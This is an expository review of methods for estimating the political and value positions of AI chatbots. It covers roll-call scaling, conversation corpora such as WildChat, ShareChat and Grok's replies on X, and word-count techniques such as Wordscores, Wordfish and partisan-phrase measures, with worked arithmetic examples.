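# Estimating the political and value positions of AI systems from the text they produce in use

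## What a position estimate is, and which texts it is drawn from

Political scientists place politicians and parties on scales, most often from left to right, based on how they vote, where their money comes from, and what they say and write. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, researchers have tried to place AI systems on the same scales. In many early studies, they gave the systems political questionnaires. More recently, researchers have examined the text that the systems produce for ordinary users and readers, to find out what position the text takes and whether that position changes when a company replaces one version of a model with another.

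A position estimate is an estimate of a latent position, a place on a scale that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from behaviour. For an AI system, that behaviour is writing. "Position" here means a pattern in what a model writes, so a researcher can estimate it without deciding whether the model believes anything.

### From roll-call votes to text

The standard case is a legislator. No document states how conservative a member of the US Congress is, but her votes are public, and so are everyone else's. A researcher lays the votes out as a grid, with a row for each member and a column for each bill, and looks for the arrangement of members along a line that best accounts for who votes with whom. In one common version, the chance that member $i$ votes yes on bill $j$ is

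$$P(\text{yes}_{ij}) = F(b_j\theta_i - a_j)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the member's position, $a_j$ is how hard the bill is to vote for in general, and $b_j$ is how strongly, and in which direction, the bill separates members at one end of the line from those at the other. $F$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The researcher estimates all the $\theta$, $a$ and $b$ values together from the votes. A bill that everyone supports gets a $b$ near zero and barely affects anyone's estimated position. Reversing the sign of every $\theta$ and $b$ fits the votes equally well, so the researcher has to use members whose politics are well known to decide which end of the line is the left.

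Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, applied this method to 43 language models. They collected 1,221 floor votes by 1,327 members of Congress since January 2007, told each model to pretend to be a member of the House and answer yay, nay or abstain, and then placed members and models in the same space. They did the same with 1,749 Supreme Court cases, using Antonin Scalia to fix the conservative end and Ruth Bader Ginsburg to fix the liberal end.

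Text scaling methods place texts or their authors on a continuous scale. They follow the same logic as methods based on votes, but use word counts or a reader's judgment of a passage in place of yes and no votes. Chatbot replies are harder to compare than votes, because members of the same Congress mostly vote on the same bills, while chatbots answer whatever their users ask. Two models may never have faced the same question, so a difference in their text may come from a difference in their users.

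A reply can also reveal more than a political position. A reply about rent control may lean left or right, while one about leaving a steady job may come across as cautious, warm or blunt, qualities that do not belong on a left-right scale. These are expressed values, meaning normative considerations that a response states or shows, and Anthropic's researchers have catalogued them in conversations with its Claude models. Political positions and expressed values need separate treatment because political scales have outside reference points (legislators, party manifestos, surveyed voters) and values mostly do not. Even political opinions do not fit neatly on one axis. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) scored the opinions that chatbot users themselves expressed on an economic and a social axis, and the two scores correlated at only 0.21 to 0.36, depending on the collection.

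### What a single average can mean

Many studies in this area use the term "political bias". Aldahoul and colleagues avoid it because bias means distance from a true value, and they argue that nobody has defined political neutrality well enough to measure distance from it. Under their behavioural definition, a model has an ideology if its answers to repeated political questions show fairly stable patterns of expressed positions, and if those patterns fit into the spaces that political scientists already use for people.

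They add a qualification that matters a great deal for everything built on the definition. A person's politics hold up at least somewhat across settings. A model's expressed positions depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, the role it has been told to play, the sampling settings and the training objectives. So there is no single position waiting for discovery behind the answers. There is a family of response patterns, one for each combination of circumstances. Written out, an average position for model $m$ is something like

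$$\bar{s}_m = \sum_{x,c} w(x,c)\,E[s(y)\mid m,x,c]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $c$ is the set of conditions (role, instructions, settings), $y$ is the reply, $s(y)$ is the reply's score on the scale, and $w(x,c)$ is the share of the sample with that prompt and those conditions. The weights $w$ do not belong to the model. They come from the researcher's list of questions or from the public's habits, and with other weights the same model gets another average.

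GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model in the study, took very different positions depending on its role. As a member of Congress, it was among the most conservative of the models. As a Supreme Court justice, it was nearest the centre of the scale. As a voter answering 46 survey questions, it was among the most liberal, well to the left of the average respondent who identified as a strong Democrat. Each result correctly describes what the model did, but I see no sensible way to average them, and an average would be the wrong thing to look for. It is more useful to report the model's position separately for each role and set of questions.

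Very different sets of opinions can also produce the same moderate average. Political scientists distinguish several kinds of moderate voter: people with no opinions, people with centrist opinions, and people whose strong opinions on different issues cancel out. Aldahoul and colleagues found a good deal of this cancelling among the models. Mistral Large, for instance, took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion and a strongly conservative one on policing.

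Fixed-choice questions make it hard to tell these cases apart. The study coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, and measured inconsistency by the variance of the answers. If a share $p$ of the answers is conservative, the average is $m = 2p - 1$ and the variance is $1 - m^2$, so the variance gives no information beyond the size of the average. An average near the middle can only come from conservative and liberal answers offsetting each other, even if the model would have written a carefully balanced paragraph when free to do so. A variance of 0.60, the mean among the models, corresponds to about 82% of answers on one side, and the median voter's 0.79 corresponds to about 73%.

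### Elicited answers and text from ordinary use

An elicited answer is a model's answer to a question that a researcher asked in order to measure the model. Much of the early literature rests on such answers. As Aldahoul and colleagues recount, Motoki and colleagues compared ChatGPT's default answers to the Political Compass questionnaire with the answers it gave while impersonating a Democrat or a Republican, and Rozado gave 24 models political tests that included the iSideWith quiz. Aldahoul and colleagues object to iSideWith because it is a commercial site with opaque scoring and no psychometric validation.

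Better questions do not solve the problem with the format. In the same study, the base version of Mistral Nemo (the model before its training as a chat assistant) answered "support" to every item when that option came first and "oppose" to every item when the order was reversed. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, showed no agreement beyond chance on congressional bills once the researchers shuffled the options, with a kappa of −0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It still appears on the congressional map as one of the most liberal models, because a scaling method returns a position for any set of answers, even one that mostly reflects the order of the options.

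These are extreme cases, and most of the models did much better. Among the 33 that took a stance on at least half of the items under every wording, answers to the rephrased instructions agreed with the original answers at an average kappa of about 0.77. Asking the model to answer "as an LLM" lowered the average to 0.62, and several other models stopped taking positions. The answers are too stable to dismiss as noise, but they still depend on the framing.

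People seldom ask chatbots to support or oppose a bill. This is the more serious objection, and I think it is decisive for anyone interested in effects on users.

Zu sorted 248,935 political messages from users by purpose. About 65% asked for information or an explanation, 13% for help with writing and 12% for work on a document, while 9% were opinion and argument. Any slant users encounter will therefore mostly be in which facts a reply includes and how it frames them.

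Researchers are therefore interested in naturalistic output corpora, which are collections of text that AI systems produced in ordinary use. These corpora have their own weakness because the user influences the text. Writing and document processing make up 34% of the political messages in WildChat, the largest of the public collections. When someone asks for a letter against a new housing estate, the position in the letter is the user's. The user's tone also carries over into the replies. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *ShareChat* that more toxic users received more toxic replies on all five chatbot platforms they studied, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66.

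### Three public collections of conversations

WildChat's creators collected conversations by offering free access, without a login, to chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Users agreed in return to the release of their conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes two consent screens, the second of which reads "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." The first release has more than a million conversations, about half of them in English. A later one, WildChat-4.8M, runs to 31 July 2025, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), and Zu counts 3,176,122 conversations in it after cleaning. WildChat is the only one of the three collections that supports comparisons by both date and country, because each conversation comes with a time and a rough location. *WildFeedback* (2024) gives the licence of the original million conversations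 as the Open Data Commons Attribution License, which permits reuse with credit.

WildChat's users are people who found a free service and did not mind having their conversations published. *AI Fiction in the Wild* cites research showing that heavy users dominate WildChat more than they dominate a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs. The replies came through OpenAI's programming interface rather than the ChatGPT app, so they were presumably produced without any standing instructions the app adds. Under the behavioural definition, this difference in conditions could change the model's position.

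*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) covers many more models over a much shorter time. It contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August 2023 from about 210,000 internet addresses. Visitors to the researchers' free website could talk to one model, compare two of their choice, or compare two anonymous ones. They consented by accepting the terms of use. The public dataset includes the model's name for every conversation, but the fields listed in the paper include neither a date nor a country.

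Its conversations are spread very unevenly across models. Vicuna-13B, an open model that the site served by default, accounts for 490,712 of them, GPT-4 for 7,304 and Claude-2 for 2,241. Visitors also often came to test the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, with adversarial and explicit prompts concentrated near the start. Zheng and colleagues themselves found clusters of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted in batches.

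ShareChat instead collects conversations that users of ChatGPT and its competitors chose to share through public links. Yan and colleagues searched web archives, chiefly the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, for such links and recovered 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. ChatGPT supplied 102,740 of them, Perplexity 17,305, Grok 14,415, Gemini 7,402 and Claude 946. The dataset is open for download. For studying changes between versions, the metadata matter more than the totals. The model version is available for ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, but the time of each turn is available only for ChatGPT and Grok.

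Yan and colleagues count it as an advantage that users decided to share their conversations only afterwards, because people who know that researchers are recording them may behave differently. Zu stresses that users select what they share, passing on conversations that are interesting, useful to others or tied to their identity. Both points hold, but the selection matters more for estimating a model's position. Someone may well share a reply because it is slanted, in which case the sample depends on the slant being measured.

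### Private logs, public replies and an encyclopedia

The companies hold far more text than any of these sources. Zu cites OpenAI's figure of 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025, while the three public collections together contain 4.3 million conversations. Outsiders cannot read the companies' logs and must rely on the companies' own studies. To preserve privacy, software labels the conversations and the researchers work with totals. OpenAI's study, as Zu reports it, classed 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. Such logs come closest to ordinary private use, and they cover current models. But nobody outside the company can rerun the labelling with another definition of "political", or check a claim that a new version is no more partisan than the old one.

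Grok, xAI's assistant, also replies publicly on the social network X when users tag it in a thread. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sampled these replies minute by minute through X's programming interface, from 7 March 2025, when the feature launched, to 28 May. They collected 169,137 pairs of prompt and reply. Of the prompts, 48.9% were in English, and 76.8% of the users asked only once. Others with access to the interface can collect such replies too, except any posts deleted since.

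These replies differ from private chat in ways that matter for estimating position. Four in five prompts were posted in an existing thread, often about a contested claim, and Grok draws on current discussion on the platform when it answers. Bobek and colleagues identified the replies by Grok's account number, which stays the same when the model version changes. A change in the replies from one month to the next could therefore come from a new model, new instructions or the news.

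The articles in an AI-written encyclopedia are not written in conversation with a user. xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025, and within three days Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, had copied 883,858 of its articles, 99.8% of the total. Their copy is public. Articles seem to have been chosen by readership, since the site had about 12% as many articles as the English Wikipedia, but the matching Wikipedia pages drew roughly 69% of Wikipedia's traffic that month. Triedman and Mantzarlis paired the Grokipedia articles with Wikipedia articles of exactly the same title, so that both articles in a pair cover the same topic.

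A position estimate for Grokipedia as a whole would largely be an estimate for Wikipedia's volunteers, because they wrote much of its text. About 56% of the copied articles carry a notice that they adapt Wikipedia's text, and those are on average 90% similar to the original by the study's measure. The rest carry no notice and are on average 77% similar, though some repeat Wikipedia word for word. The article on the Mejia power station in India even keeps a grammatical error from the Wikipedia version.

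### How much of the text is political

Most chatbot conversations are not about politics. Aldahoul and colleagues used a language model to classify 42,300 WildChat conversations from the United States. They instructed it to ignore passing mentions of politics, and it marked 1,493 conversations (3.5%) as political. The table compares this with the counts for the other collections. The last column gives the approximate number of political items, calculated from the shares.

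| Collection | Counted by | Items | Political share | Political items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, US users | Aldahoul and colleagues | 42,300 conversations | 3.5% | 1,493 |
| WildChat, all users | Zu | 3,176,122 conversations | 3.3% | 105,000 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Zu | 991,075 conversations | 3.9% | 39,000 |
| ShareChat | Zu | 129,337 conversations | 18.7% | 24,000 |
| Grok's replies on X | Bobek and colleagues | 169,137 prompt-reply pairs | 38.0% | 64,000 |

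The shares depend on each study's data and methods. Zu uses a broad definition that includes tax forms, court rulings and letters to public agencies, and the classifier erred towards inclusion, marking as political about a fifth of the test messages that human coders had called non-political. Zu still finds a share of only 2.3% for North America, below the 3.5% that Aldahoul and colleagues find for American users, although a broader definition would be expected to give a higher figure. The release of WildChat or the choice of classifier must therefore matter at least as much as the definition. Zu also coded only what users wrote, so the count includes political questions that the model declined to answer but not replies that brought up politics unprompted.

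The share also changes with events. When the Associated Press called the US presidential election on 6 November 2024, the share among American WildChat users rose by 3.9 percentage points, more than the North American average.

For a position estimate, the number of political texts per model matters more than their percentage, and that number shrinks quickly once a dataset is split by model and filtered. If the 3.9% share in LMSYS-Chat-1M applied equally to every model, Claude-2 would have fewer than ninety political conversations. Aldahoul and colleagues kept only WildChat conversations of at most three turns, to get a clear opening question to replay to newer models, which reduced their set from 1,493 conversations to 1,019. This filter removes longer conversations, which are more likely to involve politics. In Zu's count, politics comes up in 2.6% of WildChat conversations with a single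 user message and in 12.4% of those with eleven or more.

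## Positions from word counts: Wordscores, Wordfish and partisan phrases

The simplest way to estimate a political position from a set of replies is to count the words in them. Left-wing and right-wing politicians favour somewhat different vocabularies, so a text that uses many of one side's words is probably close to that side. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) describes the two best-known methods of this sort, Wordscores and Wordfish, as early work and language models as the current frontier. The older methods are still worth knowing because a researcher can trace any estimate back to the words that produced it. Simple arithmetic can also show how they fail, and most of these failures occur with text written by AI systems.

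### Wordscores

*Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data* (Laver, Benoit and Garry, 2003) introduced Wordscores, a method that uses reference texts, whose positions are treated as known, to place other texts. The British example used the 1992 manifestos of Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Conservatives, with positions from a survey of experts, to place the same parties' 1997 manifestos.

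Every word in the reference texts gets a score. Let $F_{wr}$ be word $w$'s share of all the words in reference text $r$, and let $A_r$ be that text's position. Suppose someone shows you a single word from one of the reference texts without telling you which. The probability that it came from text $r$ is

$$P_{wr} = \frac{F_{wr}}{\sum_{r'} F_{wr'}}$$

and the word's score is the position you would then expect the text to have:

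$$S_w = \sum_r P_{wr}A_r$$

A word that only one reference text uses takes that text's position. A word that all of them use equally often takes the average of their positions. To place a new text $v$, the researcher averages the scores of its words, weighting each by its share $F_{wv}$ of the text:

$$S_v = \sum_w F_{wv}S_w$$

Words that appear in none of the reference texts have no score and drop out.

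Suppose a left-wing text is scored −1 and a right-wing text +1. Each has 100 words, and to keep the arithmetic short, every word other than "workers" and "taxpayers" is "the".

| Word | Left text (−1) | Right text (+1) | Word score | AI-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| workers | 8 | 2 | −0.6 | 6 |
| taxpayers | 2 | 8 | +0.6 | 4 |
| the | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Eight of the ten uses of "workers" are in the left text, so the word's score is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (+1) = −0.6. The AI-written text scores 0.06 × (−0.6) + 0.04 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0 = −0.012.

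That score doesn't show that the text is centrist, because the same formula gives the left-wing reference text only −0.036, although by assumption it stands at −1. Raw scores cluster near the middle because most words in any text are words that everybody uses. *Scaling Text with the Class Affinity Model* (Perry and Benoit, 2017) compared the speeches of government and opposition leaders in a 1991 confidence debate in the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament, and found no statistically significant difference in usage for over 95% of the words.

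### Stretching the scores back out

Laver and colleagues correct for the clustering by stretching the new texts' scores until they are as spread out as the reference positions:

$$S^*_v = (S_v - \bar{S})\,\frac{SD_{\text{ref}}}{SD_{\text{new}}} + \bar{S}$$

Here $\bar{S}$ is the mean raw score of the new texts, and the two $SD$ terms are the standard deviations of the reference positions and of the new texts' raw scores. The formula works reasonably well for a set of parties that spans the spectrum, but it can give badly wrong positions for chatbots that all write alike.

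Suppose the example has a second AI-written text, with five uses each of "workers" and "taxpayers" and therefore a raw score of 0. The two AI-written texts differ by only one word in a hundred, but the rescaling formula places them at opposite ends of the scale, at −1.006 and +0.994. With reference texts at −1 and +1, any two new texts with different raw scores end up two units apart. Adding a text from a third model would move the first two again. Laver and colleagues treat the rescaling as a choice of research design, separate from the scoring, and recommend that researchers always report the raw scores too.

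Martin and Vanberg's alternative, which Perry and Benoit describe, sets the stretch using only the reference texts. The researcher scores the two reference texts with the word scores derived from them, then chooses the stretch that returns them to −1 and +1. In the example, this means dividing by 0.036, which puts the first AI-written text at −0.33 and the second at 0. Adding a third model would not change these positions, so this method is better for comparing AI systems.

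Neither correction adds information. Wordscores comes with a standard error, which was new for political text analysis in 2003. It depends on how widely the scores of a text's words vary around the text's own score:

$$SE_v = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_w F_{wv}(S_w - S_v)^2}{N_v}}$$

where $N_v$ is the number of scored words. For the AI-written text, it comes to 0.019, which is larger than the raw score of −0.012. The text would need about 1,000 words with the same mix before its score lay two standard errors from zero. The British manifestos ran to between 10,000 and 30,000 words each, while a typical chatbot reply has at most a few hundred. A researcher therefore has to pool many replies, and the resulting position is that of the pool and not of any reply in it. The formula also treats each word as a separate draw, although words come in clusters (a reply about pensions repeats "pensions"). Perry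 and Benoit resample whole sentences to get around this.

### Which reference texts would suit a chatbot?

Laver and colleagues say that researchers must be confident of the positions of their reference texts. They also recommend that the reference texts use the same vocabulary in the same kind of setting as the texts to be placed, span the whole dimension, and contain as many different words as possible. The first recommendation is hard to meet for AI output. Laver and colleagues advise against using manifestos to place parliamentary speeches, or the reverse, because their vocabularies differ so much, and a chatbot's explanation of rent control is further from a manifesto than a speech is.

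Replies from a model deliberately tuned to the left or right would match the setting much better as reference texts. The researcher would then be assigning their positions based on what the tuning was meant to achieve, and would need a separate check that it had worked. Any reference texts also become outdated as political vocabulary changes.

### Class affinity scaling

Critics complained that Wordscores was a recipe with no statistical model behind it. Perry and Benoit supplied a closely related method that has one. They imagine a speaker who switches back and forth between modes while talking. In government mode, she draws her words as the government's leader does, and in opposition mode as the opposition's leaders do. Her position is the share of time she spends in each mode. If $p_{kw}$ is the probability of word $w$ in mode $k$ and $\theta_k$ is the share of time in that mode, then

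$$\Pr(\text{word} = w) = \sum_k \theta_k\,p_{kw}$$

The researcher estimates the $p$ values from the reference texts and then finds the shares $\theta$ that make the new text's words most probable. In the three-word example, shares of two thirds left and one third right fit the AI-written text exactly. A writer who spends two thirds of the time in the left text's mode and one third in the right's would use "workers" 6 times in 100 and "taxpayers" 4 times, as that text does. The right share minus the left share is −0.33, the same as the Wordscores figure after Martin and Vanberg's rescaling. The two methods agree closely for texts near the middle and differ more towards the extremes, because the rescaled Wordscores estimate is only the first step that a standard fitting procedure takes from the midpoint.

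Perry and Benoit also show why a classifier's confidence is a poor estimate of position. They trained a standard text classifier on the leaders' speeches and applied it to the other 55 speakers. For the median speaker, the classifier's probability for the less likely side was below 1 in $10^{85}$. Each extra word adds evidence about which side a text belongs to, so longer texts get more extreme values. A chatbot that writes long answers would therefore look more partisan than a terse one with the same politics.

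### Wordfish

Wordfish needs no reference texts. Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time-Series Party Positions from Texts*, designed it to follow parties across several elections, and demonstrated it on German manifestos from 1990 to 2005. The method treats the number of times word $j$ appears in text $i$ as a draw from a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of events that happen at some average rate. The rate depends on four quantities:

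$$y_{ij} \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_{ij}), \qquad \log\lambda_{ij} = \alpha_i + \psi_j + \beta_j\theta_i$$

The text effect $\alpha_i$ is large for long texts, and the word effect $\psi_j$ is large for common words. The text's position is $\theta_i$, and the word's weight $\beta_j$ is how sharply use of the word rises or falls along the scale. The product $\beta_j\theta_i$ plays the same role as in the model for roll-call votes, with words in place of bills. In the three-word example, "taxpayers" is four times as common at +1 as at −1, so its weight is about 0.69 ($e^{2 \times 0.69} \approx 4$). The weight of "workers" is −0.69, and that of "the" is zero.

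Everything on the right-hand side of the equation is unknown, so the fitting alternates between estimating the text quantities ($\alpha$ and $\theta$) and the word quantities ($\psi$ and $\beta$). *Wordkrill* (Riesch, 2025), which extends the method to several dimensions, describes the steps. The computer first makes rough guesses of $\psi$ from average word counts, $\alpha$ from relative text lengths, and $\theta$ and $\beta$ from the strongest pattern left in the logged counts after subtracting $\psi$ and $\alpha$. It then holds the word quantities fixed and estimates the text quantities with an ordinary Poisson regression. It shifts and rescales the positions to have mean 0 and variance 1. Next, it holds the text quantities fixed and estimates the word quantities in the same way. It repeats this cycle until the estimates converge.

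The stretching step always gives the positions a variance of 1, whether the texts come from communists and nationalists or from twenty chatbots that barely differ. Wordfish can put those chatbots in order, but the size of the gaps and the location of zero depend entirely on which texts are in the batch. A model's position of −1.2 means only that it lies 1.2 standard deviations to one side of the average text in the batch.

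### Which end is left?

As with roll-call votes, reversing every sign leaves the fit unchanged, so the researcher names two texts and requires one to have the lower value. Parschan (2026), in *Making Political Text Scaling Comparable*, ran 17 scaling methods on German and American manifestos, speeches and tweets under thousands of settings. Among the methods whose estimates shifted least with the settings, a group that includes Wordfish, between 19% and 53% of the runs came out mirrored. Parschan corrected them by flipping any run that placed two anchor parties in the wrong order. Someone who refitted Wordfish for each new version of a chatbot and forgot this step could report a reversal in its politics when only the sign had changed.

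Anchoring a scale with words is riskier than anchoring it with parties. In Latent Semantic Scaling, another method in the comparison, the researcher chooses a few seed words for each end of the scale, and the method infers the scores of other words from how they are used. The method placed the far-right AfD on the far right when the seeds were the German words for "left" and "right", but on the far left when it used a seed list from another source on the same manifestos.

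### The dimension need not be ideology

Wordfish estimates the single dimension along which word use varies most. The researcher then judges whether that dimension runs from left to right, usually by reading the words with the largest weights. Slapin and Proksch did this for the German manifestos and found that the words that best separated the parties had strong political connotations. This is in large part because manifestos belong to one genre and cover broadly the same subjects, and parties write them to set themselves apart.

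In the Irish debate, by contrast, everyone was speaking on the same motion. Perry and Benoit found that Wordfish positions correlated at 0.82 with the class affinity estimates, but Wordfish did not place the leaders of the government and the opposition at the two ends. Perry and Benoit conclude that even in this debate, the main difference in vocabulary was something other than support for the government. Riesch lists topic, style and dialect among the things that can determine the scale instead of political position.

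A corpus of chatbot replies has much more of this other variation. Replies to political messages in WildChat include explanations, letters, essays and edited documents, and the words that best separate them could easily be "dear" and "sincerely" at one end of the scale and "refers" and "includes" at the other. If the corpus mixes several companies' models, the scale may separate them by writing habits. If a researcher adds politicians' speeches to give the scale a political meaning, it may separate machines from people instead. Wordshoal, a later method, reduces the problem by fitting Wordfish within each debate before combining the results.

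Riesch also explains that the model ignores word order, assumes each word means the same thing everywhere, and treats "debts" and "liabilities" as no more alike than "debts" and "pizza". These simplifications do limited damage in long texts but matter more in a short reply, where a single "not" can reverse the position while barely changing the word counts.

### Partisan phrases

Another family of methods looks for politicians' language in other texts. Gentzkow and Shapiro developed this approach for American newspapers in *What Drives Media Slant?*. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *What Drives the Political Slant of Daily Newspapers?*, they searched the 2005 Congressional Record for phrases that members of one party used much more often than members of the other, and chose 1,000. They then measured whether each newspaper's use of those phrases was closer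 to a Democrat's or a Republican's.

Phrases carry more political information than single words. Members of both parties talk about tax, but a speaker's choice between "death tax" and "estate tax", two names for the same tax, often reveals their party. The list of phrases also gives the scale a political meaning from the start, which Wordfish cannot guarantee. But it does not supply a neutral point. Gentzkow and Shapiro say that their index compares newspapers with one another, not with a standard of unbiased reporting.

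### Why small samples exaggerate differences

Phrase lists are long and most phrases are rare, which leads to an error that is easy to make and can be very large. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, studied it in speeches to the US Congress from 1873 to 2016. They define partisanship by a guessing game. An observer who knows how often each party uses every phrase hears one phrase from an unknown speaker. If $q^R_j$ and $q^D_j$ are the probabilities that a Republican and a Democrat choose phrase $j$, an observer with no prior hunch thinks the speaker is a Republican with probability

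$$\rho_j = \frac{q^R_j}{q^R_j + q^D_j}$$

and partisanship is the probability that the observer assigns, on average, to the speaker's true party:

$$\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j q^R_j\rho_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j q^D_j(1-\rho_j)$$

A value of 0.5 means that the parties speak identically.

The trouble starts when a researcher replaces the true probabilities with observed frequencies. Take two equally large batches of replies from the same unchanged chatbot, so that the true value is 0.5. A phrase that occurs only once must fall in one batch or the other, and it then looks like a perfect marker of that batch. More generally, if a phrase occurs $n$ times in total and each occurrence is equally likely to fall in either batch, its apparent partisanship averages

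$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

That is 1 for a phrase that occurs once, 0.75 for one that occurs twice, 0.55 for ten times and 0.505 for a hundred. The errors do not cancel, because chance can only make the batches look more different.

In the congressional data, the error was large enough to reverse the historical trend. The uncorrected estimate implied that speech was no more partisan in recent years than in the past. Gentzkow and colleagues tested this estimate by assigning speakers to parties at random, which should give 0.5 in every session. The estimate stayed far above 0.5 and rose and fell much as it had with the real parties, so most of the apparent change in partisanship reflected changes in the amount of text. Even after they discarded rare phrases, dropping 99% of all phrases, a substantial error that varied over time remained.

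Two corrections worked much better. The leave-out estimator scores each speaker using phrases identified as partisan from everyone else's speech, so the speaker's own accidental choices can't affect which phrases count as partisan. The other correction, which the three prefer, fits a full model of phrase choice with a penalty that shrinks party differences to zero unless the data clearly support them. With the penalised model, the chance of correctly guessing a speaker's party from a one-minute speech was 54% in 1873–75, 57% in 1989–90 and 73% in 2007–09.

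This problem is worse when comparing chatbots by their phrases. The congressional data contain 287 million phrases, while some models in the public collections have fewer than a hundred political conversations. The model with the least text will tend to look the most distinctive. Leave-out estimates for AI output should omit at least a whole conversation at a time, and preferably everything from one user, since phrases repeat within a conversation and across a user's conversations.

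### Rozado's comparison of chatbots with Congress

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) applied the phrase method to language models. Rozado believes this was the first use of the method on AI systems. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published the report.

Rozado collected remarks in Congress from 2010 to 2022, removed 409 very common or procedural words, and counted every two-word phrase. To find the partisan ones, he used a chi-squared statistic from Gentzkow and Shapiro's work. If $r$ and $d$ are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used a phrase, and $r'$ and $d'$ are the numbers of all their other phrases, the statistic is

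$$\chi^2 = \frac{(rd' - dr')^2}{(r+d)(r+r')(d+d')(r'+d')}$$

It is zero when the phrase makes up the same share of both parties' speech, and it grows with the gap between the shares and with how common the phrase is. To exclude congressional jargon, Rozado dropped phrases outside the 200,000 most frequent in a sample of *New York Times* articles. He also dropped the 100 most frequent, many of which were names such as "New York". He kept the top 1,000 phrases for each party. The Democratic list includes "gun violence", "minimum wage" and "affordable care", and the Republican list includes "southern border", "tax increases" and "religious freedom".

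Rozado elicited all the texts. He gave each model 30 prompts on each of 27 policy topics, such as a request to discuss how the United States could refine its housing policies, and 15 prompts about each of 290 public figures. That makes 5,160 texts per model, of which 84% are about the public figures. He tested 20 chat models, 6 base models and 2 models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, that were further trained on politically slanted text.

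For each model, he then compared how its use of the 2,000 phrases was distributed with the distribution in each party's speech. His measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between two sets of shares $P$ and $Q$:

$$JSD(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_b P_b\log\frac{P_b}{M_b} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_b Q_b\log\frac{Q_b}{M_b}, \qquad M_b = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_b+Q_b)$$

The distance is zero when the two distributions match. A model's score is its distance from the Democrats minus its distance from the Republicans, so a negative score means that its text is closer to the Democrats'. In the three-word example, if we count only "workers" and "taxpayers", their shares in the AI-written text are 0.6 and 0.4. The text's distance is 0.024 from the left text and 0.086 from the right text (with natural logarithms), so its score is −0.062.

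All 20 chat models scored closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. The base models leaned the same way, but much less. LeftwingGPT was strongly Democratic, as expected, while RightwingGPT was only slightly Republican.

To validate the measure, Rozado applied it to a million articles that 48 news outlets published between 2017 and 2023. The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with ratings from AllSides, which sorts outlets into five groups from left to right. Each data point was one outlet in one year, so the same outlet can appear up to seven times, and the effective sample is closer to 48 than to the roughly 300 data points. The correlation is still good evidence that the phrases track the political leaning of American news outlets.

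A correlation doesn't show where the centre lies, because it stays the same if every score moves by the same amount. The measure could therefore rank outlets well and still give a negative score to a perfectly balanced text. The result for RightwingGPT suggests that something like this happens. The model was tuned to the right but barely crossed zero, although its policy recommendations and its answers to political questionnaires mostly matched its intended politics in the same report. Rozado suggests that LeftwingGPT may be the more slanted of the two models, or that the Democrats' phrases may be more common in everyday English. He considers the second explanation speculative because nobody has a good measure of everyday English.

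The second explanation probably accounts for at least part of this result. Any factual account of Barack Obama's presidency will mention the Affordable Care Act, and each mention adds to the count for "affordable care". "Health insurance" and "domestic violence" are also ordinary names for their subjects, while some Republican phrases, such as "fiscal year" and "marine corps", rarely come up in policy advice or biographies. The wording of the prompts may contribute too, since asking a model to refine a policy encourages it to propose government action. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the finding that they all fall on the Democratic side.

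Rozado combined the phrase counts with a language model's labels for the policy recommendations, the sentiment of the texts about public figures, and three political questionnaires. He standardised each measure across the models before averaging, so the ranking is relative to the models in the study. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2b ranked as the least slanted chat model and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the most. The other measures also pointed to the left, which makes that direction more credible than the phrase counts could on their own. However, all of the measures are based on answers to Rozado's prompts.

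### House style, hedging and the user's own words

Text from real conversations would complicate the estimates further, because chatbots have a house style (habits of phrasing that they keep whatever the subject) and often repeat what the user has just said. The table shows how these habits affect the estimates in the three-word example. The first row is the original AI-written text. The second adds 100 neutral words of padding, such as a polite opening and a closing offer of help. In the third, the user wrote "taxpayers" in the question and the reply repeats it four extra times. Wordscores uses Martin and Vanberg's rescaling, class affinity is the right share minus the left share, and the last column is the difference in Jensen-Shannon divergence. Negative values are on the left throughout.

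| AI-written text | Wordscores | Class affinity | Phrase distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.062 |
| With 100 neutral words added | −0.17 | −0.33 | −0.062 |
| With "taxpayers" repeated four more times | +0.32 | +0.24 | +0.044 |

Padding a text with words that both sides use equally halves its Wordscores estimate, because Wordscores averages over all scored words. A company could therefore make its chatbot appear more moderate by making it wordier. This padding doesn't affect the other two methods, because they give such words no weight.

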